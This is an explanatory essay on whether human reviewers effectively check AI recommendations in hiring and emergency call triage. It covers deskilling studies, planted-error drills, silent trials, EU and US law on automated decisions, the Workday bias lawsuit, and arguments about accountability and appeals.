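*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors by Budzyń and colleagues. Before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

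*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, in which thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
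|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found that the software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's skill was significantly better or worse than at the start, in an analysis that allowed for differences between individual doctors.

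The study is inconclusive. For the experienced doctors, the uncertainty range runs from about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31%, which would be a rise. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Each doctor used the software for at most a few hundred examinations, while a recruiter might work from ranked lists for years.

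People who learn a task with a machine's help may be affected differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees taught with detection software did better in later examinations than those taught conventionally. The study was based on past records of only six doctors.

Spotting a polyp on a screen is also very different from hearing that a caller is playing down her friend's injuries. Still, a service can easily take the precaution of leaving a share of cases without any machine output, as the Copenhagen trial did with half of its alerts. Staff keep practising on those cases, and the service can continually compare work done with and without the machine.

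### Why the override rate says nothing about quality

Suppose three reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations from a machine that gets 850 right.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 100 | 80 | 20 | 910 |
| Emil | 100 | 15 | 85 | 780 |
| Farah | 20 | 18 | 2 | 866 |

Dana and Emil both override 10% of the recommendations, but Dana adds 60 right answers, while Emil does as badly as someone who overrode 100 cases at random. A manager who wanted "active" reviewers would rate Farah last, although she does far better than Emil. An override rate close to zero is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that the machine is nearly always right or that reviewers are not reading the cases.

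A sudden change in one reviewer's rate can still be a useful reason to look at her cases. Judging her work requires the two counts in the middle of the table, which can be obtained only if somebody knows the right answers.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to know which of a machine's recommendations are wrong is to plant the errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose secretly altering a machine's advice and seeing whether the person using it notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. The investigators choose a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm and discuss it with the staff.

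The result of the test depends largely on which mistake is planted. Giving an unqualified applicant a score of 95 tests only whether the recruiter is paying attention. Testing whether she can catch the kind of error the software really makes takes a subtler mistake, such as filing nine years of family bookkeeping under "retail".

A drill on its own rewards suspicion, because someone who rejects every recommendation passes. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may over-correct afterwards. The test therefore needs recommendations known to be right as well as planted errors, and two results:

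share caught = planted errors she corrects ÷ all planted errors

share spoiled = right recommendations she overturns ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose a team catches 24 of 40 planted errors (60%) and overturns 20 of 400 right recommendations (5%). If all errors cost the same, the team improves on the machine only when the machine's real error rate is above a break-even point:

break-even error rate = share spoiled ÷ (share caught + share spoiled) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8%

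This team is worth having if the machine is wrong 15% of the time, but it does harm if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, unless the errors the team catches are much more serious than the ones it adds. The calculation assumes that the team would catch real errors as often as planted ones, which is doubtful if the planted ones are more frequent or easier to see.

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a team's catch rate. A team that caught 24 of them might catch anywhere from about 45% to 74% in the long run. Results for one person are much rougher. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run will catch two or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so an employer shouldn't discipline anyone over a handful of drills.

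In hiring, an employer can plant errors safely by adding invented applicants to a real batch. Altering a real applicant's score risks rejecting her if the recruiter misses the change and nobody corrects it. On a live emergency line, a false "not urgent" rating could kill someone. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid emergencies or letting staff suspend a drill, but control room staff can't know what the next call will be. Testing staff on recorded calls in a training room is safer, though they will probably listen harder than usual if they know they are being tested.

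Hunter and colleagues do not test their proposal. Staff may resent the drills or turn to other AI tools that nobody monitors.

### Comparing groups of applicants or callers

A reviewer can have a good average rate of catching the machine's errors and still miss more of them for some groups of people. To test for this, an employer can plant the same error in matched applications that differ only in the name, then compare how often reviewers catch it. An emergency service can run the same test with recorded calls in which speakers with different accents read the same script.

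These comparisons require many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers catch 70% of errors for one group and 60% for another, a tester needs about 350 planted errors for each group. No single recruiter will review that many, so an employer has to pool results from many recruiters, and a small employer may need to share the test with others that use the same software. The tester also needs to compare the share spoiled between groups, because a reviewer who overturns good scores more often for one group harms that group just as much.

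### Running the machine silently

An organisation can first run the machine on live cases and hide the results from staff. *AI as an intervention* describes these *silent trials* as a way to see how a model behaves in real conditions without affecting anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports a silent trial in Britain's National Health Service, in which radiologists never saw the software's findings. The team reviewed the findings afterwards and used them to choose the settings.

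A silent trial of cardiac arrest alerts would need about 200 arrests to measure an expected sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 points. In Copenhagen, which has 130,000 calls a year, 0.66% of them for cardiac arrests, that would take about 12 weeks. The ambulance service would also need a registry or hospital records to find the arrests that both the program and the dispatchers missed. For programs that predict deterioration, a silent trial avoids most of the distortion that comes from treating flagged patients.

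A silent trial can't show what people will do with the advice. In Copenhagen, the program outperformed dispatchers on recorded calls by about 10 points, but showing dispatchers its alerts produced no significant gain. The next step is therefore to show the output in a random half of cases. Practice in silent trials is also still unsettled. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for them in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers report them.

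A silent trial shows an employer which applicants the machine would have ranked differently from the recruiters, but not which ranking was better. The employer can get some evidence on that by interviewing a few applicants whom the recruiters rejected and the machine ranked highly, and a few whom the recruiters chose and the machine ranked low, without telling the interviewers which group each applicant is in.

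## Who answers for the decision in law

Few laws require an employer or an ambulance service to test its reviewers. Most rules on automated decisions require only that a person takes part and has the power to change the result. Several also exempt software from stricter duties when a person has the final say, so how an organisation describes its reviewer's job can determine which law applies.

### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

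The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*. A system can fall into this class because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 4(a) of the annex lists systems for recruiting or selecting people. Point 5(d), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients.

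A listed system can fall outside the class if it does only narrow procedural or preparatory work and poses no significant risk. As Zhao and Wei point out, this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The European Commission has published examples of where it draws the line, including those for emergency systems in *Essential Services*.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
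| Hiring | Ranking or shortlisting applicants, scoring their answers, targeting job advertisements, producing risk scores from background checks | Scheduling interviews, organising CV information in a searchable database, checking a professional licence against an official register |
| Emergency response | Rating calls by urgency, listening to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency, flagging urgent calls in the queue, prioritising patients in an emergency department | Transcribing calls and picking out keywords, if the software doesn't rate the call |

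Leaving the final decision to a person doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class. The European Commission counts a ranking program as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Cardiac arrest alerts like those in Copenhagen would be high-risk for a similar reason.

The right-hand column includes CV-organising and transcription software, whose errors can do serious harm. The Commission assumes that organising CV information has no material effect on who gets the job, but the software can misfile an applicant's experience. Transcription errors could mislead a call-taker even if the software never rates a call.

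These examples are guidance. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

### What the Act requires of the person

Article 14 requires the company that makes a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for her own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

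Article 26 requires the employer or emergency service using the system to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer or service must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them. The article has no exception for emergency callers, so ambulance services will need a way to tell them without delaying the call.

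Public bodies must also assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. This duty would cover a public ambulance service but not most private employers. Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a listed system a right to an explanation of the system's role in that decision.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a number of the machine's errors that the overseer must catch. A court might later read "effectively" as requiring evidence that she catches some, but the duties don't apply yet.

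The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left both articles unchanged but weakened the general duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The regulation also lets employers and other users process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. That would make it easier to compare how reviewers treat different groups, but nobody has to make the comparison.

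### Later dates and older systems

The same law postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They now apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Triage software can fall into either group. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* quotes the Commission's view that emergency triage systems may be medical devices.

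Systems already in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An employer that installs a ranking program in November 2027 could keep using it for years without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a public ambulance service, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change. Frequent updates should bring many hiring tools under the Act, but their makers will have a reason to describe the updates as minor.

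The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

Since 2 August 2026, an AI system that talks to people in the EU has had to make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, an automated phone line has to announce this at the start of the call. Two professors say the New Orleans crash line doesn't explicitly tell callers they are speaking to an AI, so it would probably break this rule in Europe.

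### When a score is itself the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

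European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that an employer can't avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "reject" as a token gesture. They say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to explain the score it had given her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with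 the person. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the lender often couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants for employers. If recruiters reject nearly everyone below a certain score, the scoring may legally count as the decision, even though a recruiter handles each rejection. A ranked list is a harder case because no recruiter ever makes a decision about the bookkeeper ranked 140th. The ranking did more to exclude her than any person did, but the Court's ruling was about credit, and it isn't clear how far it extends to rankings.

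The "draws strongly" test is also awkward to apply to machines that perform well, because even careful reviewers will rarely override them. To show that its reviewers read the files, an employer needs records of what they looked at and which of their overrides were right.

In a second credit case in February 2025, the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result about them. A company that claims trade secrecy must let the authority or court weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

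### Hiring rules in New York, Colorado and California

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit's main measure is a ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

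Suppose a program passes 120 of 400 women (30%) and 240 of 600 men (40%). The ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under long-standing federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of adverse impact, but the city doesn't require a minimum ratio. The audit also doesn't test whether the scores predict good work, and a program that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1.

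New York City's rules on automated hiring tools cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer can therefore avoid the required bias audit by saying that its recruiters give other things more weight. In 2024, researchers looked for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

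Colorado's 2024 AI law lets people appeal an adverse decision about a job, a loan or health care, with human review where technically feasible. It makes an exception where a delay might put someone's life or safety at risk, which suits the difference between a job application and an emergency. But in 2025 the legislature postponed the law until the end of June 2026 while it considered changes, so an employer needs to check the current text.

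Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that the state's ban on employment discrimination covers automated systems. They require employers to keep related records for four years, and an employer's testing for bias can count for or against the employer in a dispute. The state's privacy regulations, which apply to hiring tools from 1 January 2027, require notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

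California's privacy rules apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, but they define human involvement more precisely than most laws do. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list would struggle to meet the second condition for the candidates further down.

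### Can the software company be liable?

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

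American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday hadn't refused to employ Mobley. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that in June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the discrimination claims.

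In the lawsuit against Workday, Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a group without anyone intending it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A 2025 presidential order turned federal agencies away from disparate impact cases, but private plaintiffs can still bring them, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

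Workday says the claims are false, that its tools make no hiring decisions, and that its customers keep full control. This position helps the company in two ways. If recruiters make the decisions, the software is less likely to count as anyone's agent, and if each employer uses it differently, applicants will find it harder to sue together. The plaintiffs argue that the same screening logic runs across all the employers, and they asked for class status in September 2026 (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). In November, Workday urged the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they couldn't show the tools had been used against them in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

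The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminated, and some cases end before that question comes up. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### Triage software and emergency lines

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that helps diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.

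A triage nurse with a minute per patient may not have time for such a review. The FDA made this point about time-critical decisions in its 2022 guidance, though it issued a somewhat looser version in January 2026. A professional would have nothing to review in an alert like Copenhagen's, which gave no reason. The exemption also wouldn't cover software that advises call-takers with no clinical training, because they aren't health professionals.

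These rules are about medical products. They don't cover when an AI agent may answer an emergency centre's phone, what it has to pass on to a person or how quickly. The United States appears to have no federal rule written for that purpose. In *Governing AI in emergency communications* (Ramos), a Californian police chief recommends introducing AI in phases and keeping human judgement at the centre of critical decisions, but cites no rule that centres must follow. Someone harmed by a mistake might sue for negligence, but many states limit such claims against 911 centres.

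New York City's Local Law 144 may entitle a bookkeeper applying for a job there to ten business days' notice that a program will score her, but it does not cover people who call 911. The EU will regulate such programs in both hiring and emergency response, though its emergency rules are still at least a year away.

### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examines 41 policies that require such oversight and says he thinks they can do harm. Some of these policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that staff may depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can spot a machine's mistakes, but Green argues from experimental evidence that people mostly can't.

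If he is right, the requirement gives false reassurance. Instead of defending a faulty tool, a government agency can say that a person checks every case. Managers and suppliers can promote the tool for its accuracy, then blame the front-line worker when it fails, because she had the final say.

Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that one is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan.

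His claim about people's abilities does not hold in every setting compared here. The Danish recruiters corrected part of their program's gender imbalance, and the child maltreatment hotline staff resisted some wrong scores. But his proposal allows for reviewers who succeed. It only requires whoever relies on a reviewer to show that she does, and an employer could do so with the planted errors and comparison groups already described. Zhao and Wei similarly argue that a human reviewer of hiring software is weak evidence of safety unless she has the time, authority and information to correct it.

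The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Madeleine Clare Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automated flight suddenly had to control the aircraft by hand.

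A recruiter or dispatcher is in a similar position when software fails. Suppose the software is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, as the team in the earlier drill example did. The other 60 errors go out under her name, although the software made them and she performed well. If she also overturned 5% of the 850 correct answers, she would add about 42 errors of her own. Investigators who start from one harmed applicant or patient see only that she approved the decision. To treat her fairly, they would also have to ask how many cases she had, what was on her screen and how often the software was wrong.

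### Reasons to keep a person besides accuracy

Accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the lawyers Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list nine roles that a person in an automated system might play. These include correcting errors, keeping the system going when the machine fails, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they have in mind, because each needs different skills and working conditions.

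The right to appeal is probably the most useful of these in hiring. A reviewer who checks a score sees the same file as the machine, but an applicant who appeals can add to it. The woman who kept her family's accounts can explain what the nine years involved, and the person who hears her appeal doesn't have to be better than the machine at judging the original CV. Appeals also take less work than checking every case, since most people won't make one. But an applicant who doesn't know that a program misread her CV has no reason to appeal, so the right is of little use without notice and an explanation.

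An appeal works badly in an emergency because it comes too late. Callers need a way to object during the call, by insisting that something is wrong or asking to speak to a person. Having a person available immediately is therefore more important than having one approve every rating.

The ability to give reasons is a weaker argument for having people decide. A recruiter can say she rejected someone for lack of payroll experience, and the applicant can dispute it. But people also make up reasons after deciding, and anyone can see exactly how a simple points formula produces a score. A person's advantage is that she can answer questions about her reasons and change her mind when her answers are unconvincing.

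Responsibility raises the problem Elish described. A person can testify, lose a licence or apologise, and a program can't do these things in any way that matters to the person harmed. That is a reason to hold a person accountable, but not necessarily the person at the screen. The manager who chose the software, set the threshold and decided how many cases each reviewer handles usually had more control over the errors.

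Resilience is the most practical reason in emergency work. In Copenhagen, the dispatchers went on answering calls when the program's servers went down.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that such reasons justify a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead, since people, too, can be biased, inconsistent and hard to question. His proposal suits triage, where a wrong rating can kill and the patient gains little from knowing that a person made it. I find it less convincing for hiring, where selective labels make it hard to show that a machine is well calibrated for the people it rejects.

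### How rejected people react

Evidence on what people want from a human reviewer comes mostly from experiments with imagined decisions. Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people how they would want an algorithm's decision about them reviewed. Participants preferred review by a person, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They rated human review with a chance to take part as the fairest. Their reasons included a better chance of a favourable result and the hope that someone would fully understand their situation.

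A person's involvement seems to do less to soften the rejection itself. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how people react when an algorithm or a person accepts or rejects their application. People accepted by an algorithm were less pleased than those accepted by a person, but the difference was smaller among people who were rejected. The researchers' explanation is that people like to take credit for success, which is easier when a person has recognised it, but can easily blame a rejection on someone or something else.

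These experiments measured feelings and preferences, and people turned down for a job they badly wanted may react differently. The preferences of the Philippine applicants who picked the AI interviewer don't settle the question either, because they knew a human recruiter would make the decision.

If the results hold for real applicants, an employer gains little goodwill by having a recruiter sign rejections that a program has effectively made. The employer would do better to have her spend that time with applicants who ask for a second look and hear from them what the program missed.
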